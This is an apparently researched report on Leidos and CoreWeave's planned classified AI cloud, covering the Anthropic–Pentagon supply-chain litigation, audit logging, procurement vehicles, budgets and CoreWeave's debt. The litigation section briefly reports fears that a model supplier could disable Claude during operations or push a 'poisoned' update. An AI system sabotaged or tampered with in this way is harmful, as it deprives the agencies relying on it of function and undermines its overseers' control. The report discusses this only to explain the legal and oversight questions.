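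Each side has a point that the other has not really answered. A contract term is a clumsy way to govern surveillance, since an agency can avoid it by buying a different model. But a promise to stay within the law is only as reliable as the means of checking it, and very few people can check a classified system. Neither argument settles the separate legal question of what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, and the litigation was about the penalties.

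### What the courts decided

The department had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit (appeals court) |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2–1 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
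| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion stays in force |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found the official reasons unconvincing. The department had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and relied on the risk of a "poisoned" update. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model.

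The D.C. Circuit judges applied a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a supplier can pose a risk by manipulating a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude in training, and the department could not be expected to keep using old versions that were "trapped in amber". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" such manipulation. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about regulation.

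Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" in the same law and concluded that it meant deceptive acts, but Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. For now, though, the September ruling applies to the department's own systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still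 listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

Michael told reporters on 10 September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models and would move the rest by the end of the month.

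### What the dispute means for this cloud

CoreWeave has a direct interest in the outcome because Anthropic is one of its customers. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would have forced CoreWeave to choose between renting GPUs to Anthropic and supplying the military. A preliminary injunction had blocked the ban before CoreWeave and Leidos announced their plan in July, and Judge Lin ruled in August that Hegseth had no authority to impose it.

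The government had itself retreated from the ban by telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website. The September ruling reportedly concerns the use of Claude in the department's systems and in contractors' work on those systems. CoreWeave can therefore probably keep Anthropic as a commercial customer, but it could not expect to offer Claude to the department on a classified cluster while the exclusion stands.

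The majority's reasoning could also apply to infrastructure companies, although the case did not involve one. If a supplier is a risk because it might stop its product from working for honourable reasons, a company that can switch off a cluster seems to be a greater risk than one that has no access to its own model after delivery. This gives CoreWeave and Leidos another reason to design the service so that neither can stop it from outside, and to avoid terms of use that the department might dislike. That incentive will worry people who want suppliers to act as a check on the government.

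The department's response to the dispute may help the two companies. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whichever company made it, and that the priority was now to have several. An agency with that policy needs a cloud that can run models from different developers and replace one without rebuilding everything around it. CoreWeave does not depend on selling its own model, so it could argue convincingly that it is neutral.

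### Keeping records that overseers can use

CoreWeave and Leidos list "auditability" and "model governance" among the basic requirements for their service but give no details of either. The terms could mean a lot or very little, depending on what an agency writes into the contract.

Auditability should mean that someone can find out afterwards what happened. Suppose an AI summary wrongly stated that a foreign unit had left its base. An investigator would need to know who asked the question, which version of the model answered, which reports the software gave it, what it wrote, and whether the analyst changed anything before passing it on. CoreWeave's existing access records would help only with the first of these, because they show who entered a system but not what the system produced.

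Storage space is unlikely to prevent agencies from keeping full records. By the earlier estimate, one rack could answer about 23 questions a second, each with roughly 5,500 tokens of input and output combined. At four bytes a token, a rack running nonstop would produce about 44 gigabytes of text a day, or 16 terabytes a year. The disks that come with a single rack could hold three years of these records.

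The main difficulty with auditing is secrecy, because a log of prompts and answers is as sensitive as the most sensitive report in it, and auditors could not read entries from compartments they lack access to. One solution is to keep two records. The first holds the full text, under the same restrictions as the original material. The second lists only the time, the user's role, the type of task, the model version and a digest of the full entry. More people could read the second record and look for odd patterns, such as a sudden increase in searches about Americans, then ask someone with the right access to check the full text.

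If each entry also includes the digest of the one before it, nobody can delete or alter an old entry without breaking the chain. This works only if someone outside the team that runs the system saves a copy of the latest digest regularly. Otherwise that team could rewrite the whole chain.

Model governance is more about decisions than records. It determines who approves a model for a given task, who can withdraw it, and who knows where it is in use. More than six months after the order to remove Claude, for example, about a tenth of the department's classified AI work still ran on Anthropic's models. Some of that delay must have come from ordinary software replacement and retesting. But an agency withdrawing a model because of a dangerous fault rather than a contract dispute would want to move much faster, and for that it would need an up-to-date list of every system that used the model.

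Inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing and waste inside agencies, and the congressional committees that oversee defence and intelligence would be the natural readers of these records. Their access depends on clearances and on what the agency chose to write down. The Anthropic case suggests that Congress does not automatically get a full explanation. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to notify committees of a designation and explain the basis for it, and also to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Hegseth sent the committees letters, but Judge Lin found that neither the letters nor the rest of the official record described what other measures he had considered.

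Outsiders find it even harder to get information. The Intercept had to sue for the military contract records used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Much of the detail about how the department tests Claude and what Anthropic can see became public only because Anthropic went to court, which a supplier on good terms with its customer has no reason to do.

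Congress could require more. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include strong limits in the annual defence bill for 2027. Committee approval alone does not make the rules law, so an agency that bought the Leidos and CoreWeave service now would be wise to specify what its logs contain, how long it keeps them, and which inspectors can read them without asking either company.

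## How do agencies buy classified computing, and who already sells it?

An agency can rent GPUs for classified work only if Congress has appropriated money it can use for that purpose and it has a contract to order through. Leidos and CoreWeave wrote in July that "federal appropriation priorities" would help determine what they build, and in early December 2026 Congress still had not finished the defence budget for the year. At that time, CoreWeave was not on either of the main contracts for classified cloud services, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were on both.

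### From a budget request to an order

Money normally reaches a project like this in five steps:

1. **Budget request.** The president asks Congress for money for a fiscal year, which starts on 1 October.
2. **Authorization.** Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and says what the Department of War may do. It does not release any money. (It also has nothing to do with a security official's authorization of a computer system.)
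3. **Appropriation.** A separate law lets agencies spend, account by account. Cloud rental usually comes out of operating money, which expires after a year. Buying GPUs outright usually takes procurement money, which lasts for three.
4. **Contract vehicle.** A contracting office picks one or more companies and sets the terms on which agencies can order from them. The vehicle has a ceiling, the most that agencies may order, but suppliers have no guarantee of getting anywhere near it.
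5. **Task order.** An agency orders something specific and "obligates" money, meaning that it legally commits to pay. In June 2026, for example, the Navy's cloud office placed orders with four cloud companies under one vehicle, as Smith (2026) reported in *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*.

A vehicle can sit ready for years before an agency has the money to use it, and the reverse also happens.

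The steps favour renting over building. Suppose the agency with the field-report model wants six racks. If it has operating money for cloud services and a contract vehicle that covers them, it could place an order this year. If it wants its own building and GPUs, it has to ask Congress for the money. The fiscal 2028 request is nearly complete, so the project would probably go into the 2029 request. The money would then arrive in October 2028 at the earliest, unless Congress let the agency move funds from something else.

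### What Congress has provided for 2027

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes the Department of War's $29.5 billion request for an "AI Arsenal" in fiscal 2027. The department wants to build SCIF-accredited data centres for classified computing at several sites and fill them with GPUs, replacing what its budget documents call "scattered clusters". The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports a $4.2 billion procurement line for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure". These figures probably overlap, so adding them could count the same money twice.

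The government would own these data centres, which is a stricter meaning of "sovereign" than Leidos and CoreWeave seem to intend. A department with its own GPUs would have less need to rent them, but it would still need people to install and run them. CoreWeave built Omni for customers who own their hardware, so the AI Arsenal could bring the company business as well as compete with it.

The request has a serious weakness because it depends on budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The $4.2 billion line has no money in the ordinary budget and had none in 2025 or 2026. It will stay at zero unless Congress passes a reconciliation bill that includes it.

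That now looks likely. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation. House Republicans offered a framework with $60 billion, and the Senate did not vote on one before the November midterm elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). President Trump urged senators to pass the full amount before Democrats take control of Congress in January. But Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen" (quoted in Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). Rogers thought a smaller bill might pass to cover the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran. Funding for AI data centres would have to compete with funding for missiles in that bill.

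Michael, the department's technology chief, had warned in June that without the money it would "not be able to buy as much or move as fast", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. MeriTalk also quotes a congressional committee that had already called it "risky and uncoordinated" to fund major defence purchases this way.

The ordinary bills would provide less money. The House version of the authorization act leaves out the $350 billion, MeriTalk reported, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in September that Congress had not yet passed an authorization act for the year. The House Appropriations Committee approved its defense spending bill by 34 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). Members had added a demand for scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases (Picon, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, 2026),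 which could slow the AI Arsenal if the department wanted to build on its own land.

Senate appropriators tried to keep part of the reconciliation request in November by moving nearly $69 billion of it into their ordinary bill. Little of this money is probably for AI computing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* assigns $9.4 billion of it to Golden Dome, a missile defence programme, and $5.7 billion to the F-35 fighter. It also describes $40.6 billion of munitions contracts that appear to be part of the same $69 billion. If they are, about $13 billion remains for everything else, less than half of what the department wanted for the AI Arsenal in 2027 alone.

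The Senate bill also funds intelligence agencies, but their detailed budgets are secret. One of them could already have money for a classified GPU cluster without any outsider knowing.

### What a stopgap budget delays

Congress has funded the government until 11 December with a stopgap law called a continuing resolution (Marcia Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). On 8 December, the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) set out a replacement that includes full-year money for Congress itself, military construction and veterans, but leaves out the main defence bill. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027. If it passes, the defence department will spend nearly half of the fiscal year on temporary funding.

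Under a stopgap funding bill, agencies generally keep spending at last year's rate and the department cannot begin new projects. A programme with no money in 2026, such as the sovereign infrastructure line, therefore could not start even if lawmakers supported it. Congress can exempt a project by name. In November the White House wanted exemptions for Golden Dome and a battleship, according to a Newsroom America summary.

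A stopgap budget would matter less for a small rental. An agency that paid for cloud services last year can usually keep paying for them, and might fit a modest GPU order into the same budget. The effect on Leidos and CoreWeave therefore depends on what their first customer wants. A few racks in an existing SCIF might go ahead, but a new classified data centre would almost certainly have to wait, though agency staff could work on its design in the meantime.

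### The two main contract vehicles

The CIA runs the Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E) contract, through which the whole Intelligence Community buys cloud services. In November 2020 it chose AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM, which compete for each order. The CIA has not published a maximum value for the contract, but in early planning documents it suggested the work could be worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. Orders are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how much work each company has won. AWS had a head start because it had held the CIA's previous cloud contract alone since 2013.

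More is public about the Department of War's contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have held since 2022. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* (2023) requires the contractor to provide the staff, equipment and facilities, so the department buys a service rather than machines.

JWCC also shows that a contract's ceiling is a poor guide to spending. MeriTalk put the task orders at more than $3.9 billion, against a ceiling of $9 billion. But Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) cites data showing that the department had obligated only about $1 billion. Obligations probably trail task orders because the orders run for several years and the department commits money as it goes. AWS had $564 million of the obligated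 money, or 55%, and Microsoft had 28%.

The department is replacing JWCC with the Unified Cloud Marketplace, which has a Core contract for "hyperscale" companies, which run very large general-purpose clouds, and a Premier contract for most other suppliers. Core covers everything from unclassified data to SCI (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*). The table compares the contract vehicles.

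| Vehicle | Suppliers | Ceiling | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2E | AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Not published | In use since 2020 |
| JWCC | AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | $9 billion | In use since 2022 |
| Marketplace: Core | US hyperscale companies | $21.6 billion | Bids due 6 October 2026; up to 10 years |
| Marketplace: Premier | Smaller clouds, software companies, start-ups | Not published | Awards expected July–September 2027 |

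CoreWeave is large but specialized, so Premier's category for "non-hyperscale infrastructure" fits it much better than Core does. According to the official notice, reposted by FedOps, the marketplace will take services from any approved provider, "not limited to the current hyperscalers". But the services need a provisional authorization, which is the department's own security assessment, and CoreWeave is not known to have one.

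The dates may also slip. The department had planned to launch JWCC's replacement by March 2026, but did not ask for final bids on the first part until September.

### Could CoreWeave sell through Leidos?

A company without a place on a contract vehicle can usually still work as a subcontractor to a company that has a suitable contract. An agency could order a complete analysis system from Leidos, and Leidos could pay CoreWeave for the computing. CoreWeave would still need the security approvals, but not its own vehicle. This is probably CoreWeave's main commercial reason for the partnership.

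An order for CoreWeave computing has to fall within the scope of Leidos's contract. A contract for software support may not cover a data hall of GPUs, and a rival could protest if an agency used it to buy them. Defense Department policy is another obstacle. In 2023 the department's chief information officer told the military services to use JWCC for new Secret and Top Secret cloud services where JWCC offered them. An office that wanted CoreWeave might therefore have to explain why AWS or Microsoft would not meet its needs.

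Selling through one of the existing JWCC holders is less promising. The Core contract calls for a third-party marketplace, where a holder's customers can buy other companies' products. CoreWeave could perhaps offer its Weights & Biases software there, but Amazon has little reason to help a competitor rent out GPUs.

A prototype agreement might be the quickest way for Leidos and CoreWeave to start selling to an agency. These agreements are exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules, and if the agency held a competition for the prototype, it can often buy the full version from the same supplier without holding another. Leidos has a $99 million prototype agreement with Cyber Command, though it is for planning software. A single cluster for one agency would suit this approach, because both sides could test whether CoreWeave's platform works behind an air gap before either committed to a large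 site.

### What the established suppliers already run

All four JWCC holders sell services for Secret and Top Secret work. The comparison below is rough because the government does not publish a full list of approvals, and an approved environment may lack many of the services in the supplier's commercial cloud.

| Supplier | Classified levels | GPUs for classified work | Some known users |
|---|---|---|---|
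| AWS | Secret, Top Secret; Secret Restricted Data for the NNSA | Current number not published; 100,000 announced | Intelligence agencies, NNSA, Northrop Grumman |
| Microsoft | Secret, Top Secret | Not published | Department of War |
| Google | Secret, Top Secret | Not published | US Air Force |
| Oracle | Secret, Top Secret | Not published | Department of War |
| CoreWeave | None publicly known | None publicly known | None publicly known |

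The third column matters most for AI, but it is nearly empty. A supplier can be approved at every level and still have only a few racks of modern GPUs. Without GPU counts, outsiders can't tell whether agencies are short of classified AI computing or have more than they use.

AWS has published the most about its plans. On 30 June 2026 it announced its Secret Cloud for Industry. Amazon says contractors have had to build and maintain their own computer systems for classified projects. They can now connect from their existing secure facilities to an isolated part of AWS, and AWS handles the authorization. Northrop Grumman is the first to deploy the service, and AWS is offering up to $20 million in credits over three years to attract others. The service is aimed at contractors' own work, so it does not compete directly with Leidos and CoreWeave for intelligence agencies' business, but it gives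 the companies that build military systems a reason to get used to AWS.

Konkel also reported that AWS offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits on the same day. An agency earns credits by moving work from its own machines to AWS, and the offer lasts until October 2030. Amazon says only that agencies will use "the existing AWS contract", which is presumably C2E. Spread evenly, the full amount comes to about $230 million a year across all agencies. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said his agency would use the offer.

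An agency that moves its archives to AWS to earn credits will find it harder to leave AWS later, though Amazon presents the credits as a way out of "rigid vendor lock-in", meaning agencies' dependence on their old hardware. If a new provider enters the market in 2028, much of the data it needs may have recently moved to a competitor.

A third announcement from that day affects Leidos more than CoreWeave. AWS is spending $1 billion on a group that will place thousands of its engineers with customers to help build AI systems, which is close to Leidos's own business. Amazon did not say how many of the engineers have security clearances, and Leidos's roughly 25,000 cleared staff would be hard to match.

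The NNSA's cloud for nuclear weapons data is the best public example of a working service. It is already authorized, and the NNSA says it gives the agencies that design and produce weapons access to shared tools. It will also host the NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up science with AI. The NNSA did not say how many GPUs the cloud has.

### The plan for 100,000 GPUs

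In August 2026 AWS and Nvidia announced a much bigger project. They plan to build "AI factories" for the government with 100,000 GPUs at Impact Level 6 and above, according to *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026). That would be 5% of the 2 million Nvidia GPUs AWS intends to add worldwide in 2027 and 2028. Edwards gives no opening date or sites for the government's share.

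A government that wanted to train a frontier model in secret would need something like a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. At 72 GPUs per rack, the cluster would fill about 1,390 racks. At 150 kilowatts per rack, it would draw roughly 210 megawatts, about ten times as much as the average CoreWeave data centre. By the same arithmetic as before, if the GPUs were like those in the GB200 rack, they could complete a frontier training run in about 58 days.

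AWS may well spread the GPUs over several sites, though, and it cannot simply pool machines that hold data at different classification levels. If it put 60,000 on a Secret network and 40,000 on a Top Secret one, the larger group would need 97 days for the same run. Most of the GPUs will probably run inference anyway.

Like the Leidos and CoreWeave cloud, this is a plan and not existing capacity. But AWS has given a figure for its plan, a chip supplier has publicly joined it, and AWS already has approved classified regions to start from. Leidos and CoreWeave have published no equivalent to these except that CoreWeave already buys Nvidia's chips, which is only a partial match for having a supplier join the plan.

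### Leidos works with CoreWeave's rivals too

Leidos can do well even if CoreWeave does not. In March 2026, Leidos announced a $454.9 million Cloud One contract with the Air Force. ASDNews reports that it will work with AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Leidos hopes other parts of the department will adopt the same setup. If they do, Leidos's own work will make it easier for them to choose a cloud other than CoreWeave's.

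Under its January partnership with Leidos, OpenAI supplies models, which need a cloud to run on. The partnership covers national security, defence, health services and the modernisation of agencies' computer systems, according to Cheng. Leidos could in principle run an OpenAI model on a CoreWeave cluster inside a SCIF, and OpenAI already rents from CoreWeave commercially. None of the three companies has announced such a plan, and Leidos could offer the same model on another approved cloud.

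This range of partners is good for Leidos's customers, who might otherwise suspect it of recommending whatever it had to sell. It is less helpful to CoreWeave, because for the next year or two, if Leidos advises agencies honestly, it will often recommend a cloud that already has approval.

### A similar partnership: General Dynamics and Google

General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), which competes with Leidos for government technology work, has a comparable arrangement with Google. General Dynamics announced that the two companies would invest together in "mission edge AI", meaning AI for places with poor or no network connections. Google supplies a portable version of its cloud in a rugged box, and GDIT adds its own software and its knowledge of the customer.

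GDIT and Google divide the work much as Leidos and CoreWeave do, but their product was further along when they announced it. Google's hardware already had approval to hold Secret data. GDIT had also demonstrated its AI software on that hardware, supporting air transport operations at Mobility Guardian 2025, a large Air Force exercise in the Pacific. Leidos and CoreWeave have not announced an approved product or a demonstration.

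The comparison is limited, partly because the account of the exercise comes from GDIT, which called it a success but gave no measurements. The announcement also did not give the partnership's value or name a buyer for the edge product. A portable box does a different job from a hall of GPU racks. It can run a trained model on an airfield, but no one would use it to fine-tune a large one. Google and GDIT have mostly shown that it is easier to start with a small system that already has approval.

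### Does a new supplier have a good case?

Any advantage CoreWeave has over AWS would have to come from how well it runs its hardware, because AWS will use Nvidia chips of the same generations in its federal sites. CoreWeave runs dense, liquid-cooled GPU racks for some of the most demanding AI companies and has a record of offering new Nvidia systems early. But the quality of its operations is what is most likely to suffer behind an air gap.

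The argument from competition is stronger. Two companies account for 83% of the money obligated under JWCC. An agency with another serious bidder could push for lower prices even if it never switched, and it would have an alternative if its main supplier had a long outage. The department has already decided that depending on one AI model was unwise, and the same reasoning applies to clouds.

Adding a second supplier raises costs, however. If an agency has enough work to keep one cluster busy 60% of the time and splits it evenly between two clusters of that size, each runs at 30% and every useful hour costs twice as much. A large supplier that serves many agencies at the same classification level is more likely to fill the idle hours.

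Holding the data also helps established suppliers, but how much depends on the job. Copying a five-petabyte archive over a link of ten gigabits a second takes about 46 days, even if the link runs perfectly and every data owner agrees. An agency whose analysts search that archive all day would do better to run the model next to it. Fine-tuning needs far less data. The twenty thousand field reports and their summaries total about 120 megabytes, which the same link could carry in a tenth of a second. The agency would still need permission to move them, but the size of its archive would hardly matter.

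CoreWeave's best opening is therefore work that needs a lot of computing but relatively little existing data, such as fine-tuning, cyber ranges and many simulations. AWS and the others have their biggest advantage in supporting analysts, which might be the use agencies want most.

CoreWeave needs agencies to be short of classified GPUs to win even fine-tuning work. The AI Arsenal request suggests that the department expects to need far more than it has, but the request may overstate the need because it is also a bid for money, and suppliers have not published how many classified GPUs they have in service. If there is a shortage now, an agency might accept the delay and trouble of bringing in a new company. If it lasts only until AWS opens its federal sites, CoreWeave has perhaps two years to get its approvals and install a first cluster.

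## What does each company gain, and can CoreWeave pay for it?

CoreWeave would gain a kind of customer it barely has, and Leidos would gain a GPU platform without having to build one. CoreWeave could easily afford a small classified site. A large one would be harder to finance, because CoreWeave borrows against long contracts, which agencies rarely sign. In October 2026, investors also became much less willing to lend to it on other terms.

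### CoreWeave's dependence on a few customers

The Next Web presents federal work as a way for CoreWeave to rely less on a handful of giant customers, including Meta, which has committed to spend $21 billion. In its filings, CoreWeave gives the share of every customer that accounts for at least 10% of revenue, using letters instead of names. Sean (2026), in *Customer Concentration, Explained*, collected the recent figures:

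| Quarter ending | Largest customer | Second largest | Third largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 67% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| June 2026 | 36% | 26% | 10% |
| September 2026 | 30% | 24% | Under 10% |

In these figures, the largest customer's share more than halved in a year, with no known classified work contributing to the drop. The same letter can stand for different customers in different periods, so the figures don't show that any particular customer cut its spending. CoreWeave's backlog of signed contracts had already become less concentrated by November 2025, when no customer made up more than 35% of it, down from 85% at the start of that year, according to Alpha Spread.

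Two customers still supplied 54% of CoreWeave's revenue in the latest quarter. To lower that share to 50% through new business alone, CoreWeave would have needed another $293 million from other customers that quarter, or about $1.2 billion a year. That annual amount is more than the Department of War had obligated to all four JWCC companies since 2022.

Federal work can't do much for years to reduce CoreWeave's reliance on a few large customers, but the type of customer may matter more than the amount it spends. The AI laboratories and technology firms that rent most of CoreWeave's GPUs could all cut back at once if investors lost faith in AI, whereas an intelligence agency's budget depends on Congress. Approval to hold classified data might also help CoreWeave win business from banks and foreign governments, which tend to examine security closely.

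On CoreWeave's August earnings call, Agrawal, the finance chief, said the company was prioritizing deals that were "strategically important", including ones that added new customers. He also wanted attractive returns. A small federal contract could be strategically important and add a new customer even if its returns were poor.

### A platform Leidos doesn't have to build

CoreWeave expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and other capital projects in 2026, more than twice Leidos's annual revenue. Leidos could build a far smaller cloud for classified work, but it would still have to learn to run GPUs well and buy them before it knew whether agencies would rent them. Through the partnership, it can offer an agency a cluster and leave most of the buying and operating to CoreWeave.

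The plan also fits NorthStar 2030, the strategy Leidos introduced in 2025. It has five growth areas: space and maritime, energy infrastructure, digital modernisation and cyber, mission software, and managed health services. A classified AI cloud would serve the digital and software areas most directly. Leidos could charge for its usual integration work on top of the computing.

CoreWeave may also be an easier partner for Leidos than Amazon. AWS already sells to intelligence agencies and has its own engineers to place with them, so it needs Leidos less. CoreWeave has no comparable position in classified work, which should give Leidos more leverage in negotiating how to split the revenue.

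Leidos seems to risk little. If no agency buys, it loses some staff time and the cost of preparing bids, but it can still sell other clouds. Its risk would be greater if it agreed to buy the GPUs itself or promised CoreWeave a minimum amount of business.

### Fast growth and heavy debts

Dina, citing CoreWeave's results statement, reports that the company's revenue for July to September 2026 rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, and that its backlog reached $132.5 billion. But its net loss grew from $110 million to $709 million, and its interest expense from $310 million to $846 million.

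CoreWeave had an operating income of $207 million before interest, after subtracting running costs and depreciation (the gradual write-off of what it paid for its equipment). Its interest expense was about four times as large.

Operating income understates the cash available to pay lenders, because depreciation is not a cash payment. CoreWeave (2026) reported adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of $1.51 billion for the second quarter, more than twice that quarter's $640 million of interest. The company can pay its interest from earnings, but it needs outside money to keep buying GPUs. Its planned capital spending for 2026 is nearly three times its expected revenue.

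CoreWeave's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $7.5 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). That operating cash flow included $2.1 billion that customers paid in advance. Without those payments, operating cash flow would have been negative and the gap would have been wider.

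### The October sell-off

CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in October as the company became a focus of fears about an AI bubble, according to trend.at's *US-Cloud-Anbieter CoreWeave übertrifft Erwartungen* (2026). Wheatley also points to rising interest rates, which led investors to sell shares in companies that depend on borrowing to build AI data centres. CoreWeave's shares recovered a little after the November results, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026) put its market value on the day of those results at $22.4 billion, less than half of its $46.9 billion of debt.

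The bonds fell too, and yields on some of them passed 16%. A bond pays fixed interest, so its yield rises when its price falls. For example, a five-year bond that pays 9% a year yields 16% to someone who buys it for about $77 per $100 of face value. CoreWeave would have to offer new lenders a similar yield, which would mean about $160 million a year in interest for every $1 billion it borrowed.

In November, CoreWeave's Agrawal ruled out new unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027, as long as yields stayed where they were. Unsecured lenders charge more because they have a claim on the company as a whole, but not on particular GPUs or customer contracts. CoreWeave was instead planning a loan backed by customer contracts. Dina reports that early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on CoreWeave's riskier bonds.

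CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and Intrator said hardware partners such as Nvidia would supply some of the rest. The plan is sensible, but it gives up what had been CoreWeave's main source of money. Using the company's filings and loan agreements, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* that its debt rose by a net $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Of that, $14.5 billion came from the kind of unsecured borrowing CoreWeave was now giving up.

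CoreWeave's repayments are also growing. The principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion at the end of June to $11.0 billion three months later, so the company has more reason to prefer customers who pay early and sign long contracts.

### How a commercial contract pays for GPUs

A hypothetical ten-megawatt cluster shows how this normally works, and CoreWeave's figures give a rough idea of the costs. At the end of June, the company had 1.5 gigawatts of active power and $46.7 billion of property and equipment, $11.9 billion of it still under construction. That comes to about $23 million of working equipment per megawatt. New hardware costs more than partly depreciated hardware, so $25 million per megawatt is a reasonable estimate, or $250 million for the cluster.

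CoreWeave also expected to finish 2026 with annualised revenue of roughly $19 billion and at least 1.85 gigawatts of active power. That is about $10 million a year per megawatt, and at that rate the cluster would bring in about $100 million a year.

An AI laboratory signs a five-year, $500 million take-or-pay contract. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and borrow against it. CoreWeave's newest loan of this kind covers at most 70% of the capital cost, so it would provide up to $175 million of the $250 million needed here. The customer may prepay some or all of the remaining $75 million. CoreWeave said customers had prepaid on 70% of its deals in 2026.

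The laboratory's payments go into an account that pays the lenders first. At 7.25% interest, equal annual loan payments would come to about $43 million, leaving $57 million a year for electricity, rent, staff and profit. After five years the debt is repaid and CoreWeave can rent the machines out again, which can be worth a lot. Agrawal said the company had recently signed a contract running into 2029 for A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

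Lenders accept this arrangement because the contract is firm. Cape Fear Advisors found that two of the older loans include a test that expected cash from contracts be at least 1.4 times the remaining loan payments. The laboratory's $500 million easily passes, since 1.4 times five payments of $43 million is about $300 million. Under one of those loans, if a customer renegotiates its contract, CoreWeave still owes the same amount unless the lenders agree to reduce it.

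### Why agencies fit this model badly

An intelligence agency renting the same cluster would typically sign for one year, with options to renew for four more. Its money for cloud rental normally expires after a year, and federal law bars officials from committing money that Congress has not provided. The agency may expect to stay for five years, but only the first $100 million is firm.

Under the same 1.4 test, $100 million supports about $71 million of loan payments. A lender would therefore lend roughly $67 million at 7.25%, compared with $175 million for the laboratory's cluster. CoreWeave would have to find the other $108 million elsewhere, just after deciding to stop using its main alternative.

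Federal contracts also normally let the government end the work early for its own convenience. The agency then pays for what it has received and for reasonable wind-down costs, but not the profit the supplier expected on the rest. A take-or-pay customer that left after eight months, by contrast, would still owe for the full term.

Federal agencies would also usually struggle to offer prepayment, CoreWeave's preferred source of money in late 2026. Federal law generally stops them from paying for a service before they receive it, though it allows some exceptions.

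Finally, GPUs used for classified work make poor collateral for a loan. If a commercial customer leaves, CoreWeave can offer the cluster to another, but it could not do that with machines inside a SCIF. A lender would also need permission to enter the building before it could seize them.

There are several ways around these problems:

- **The agency buys the hardware.** It could use procurement money and pay CoreWeave to install and run the platform, as Omni customers do. CoreWeave would earn less but would not have to borrow for the GPUs.
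- **Leidos buys it.** This would protect CoreWeave, but Leidos would take on the risk of owning machines that no one wanted to rent.
- **The agency signs a true multi-year contract.** Some federal contracts run for several years and set an amount the agency must pay if it cancels. A lender could count on that amount, though the agency would need legal authority for the deal and might have to set money aside.
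- **CoreWeave absorbs the risk.** It could use its own cash if the site was small, and charge more to cover the chance that the agency left early.

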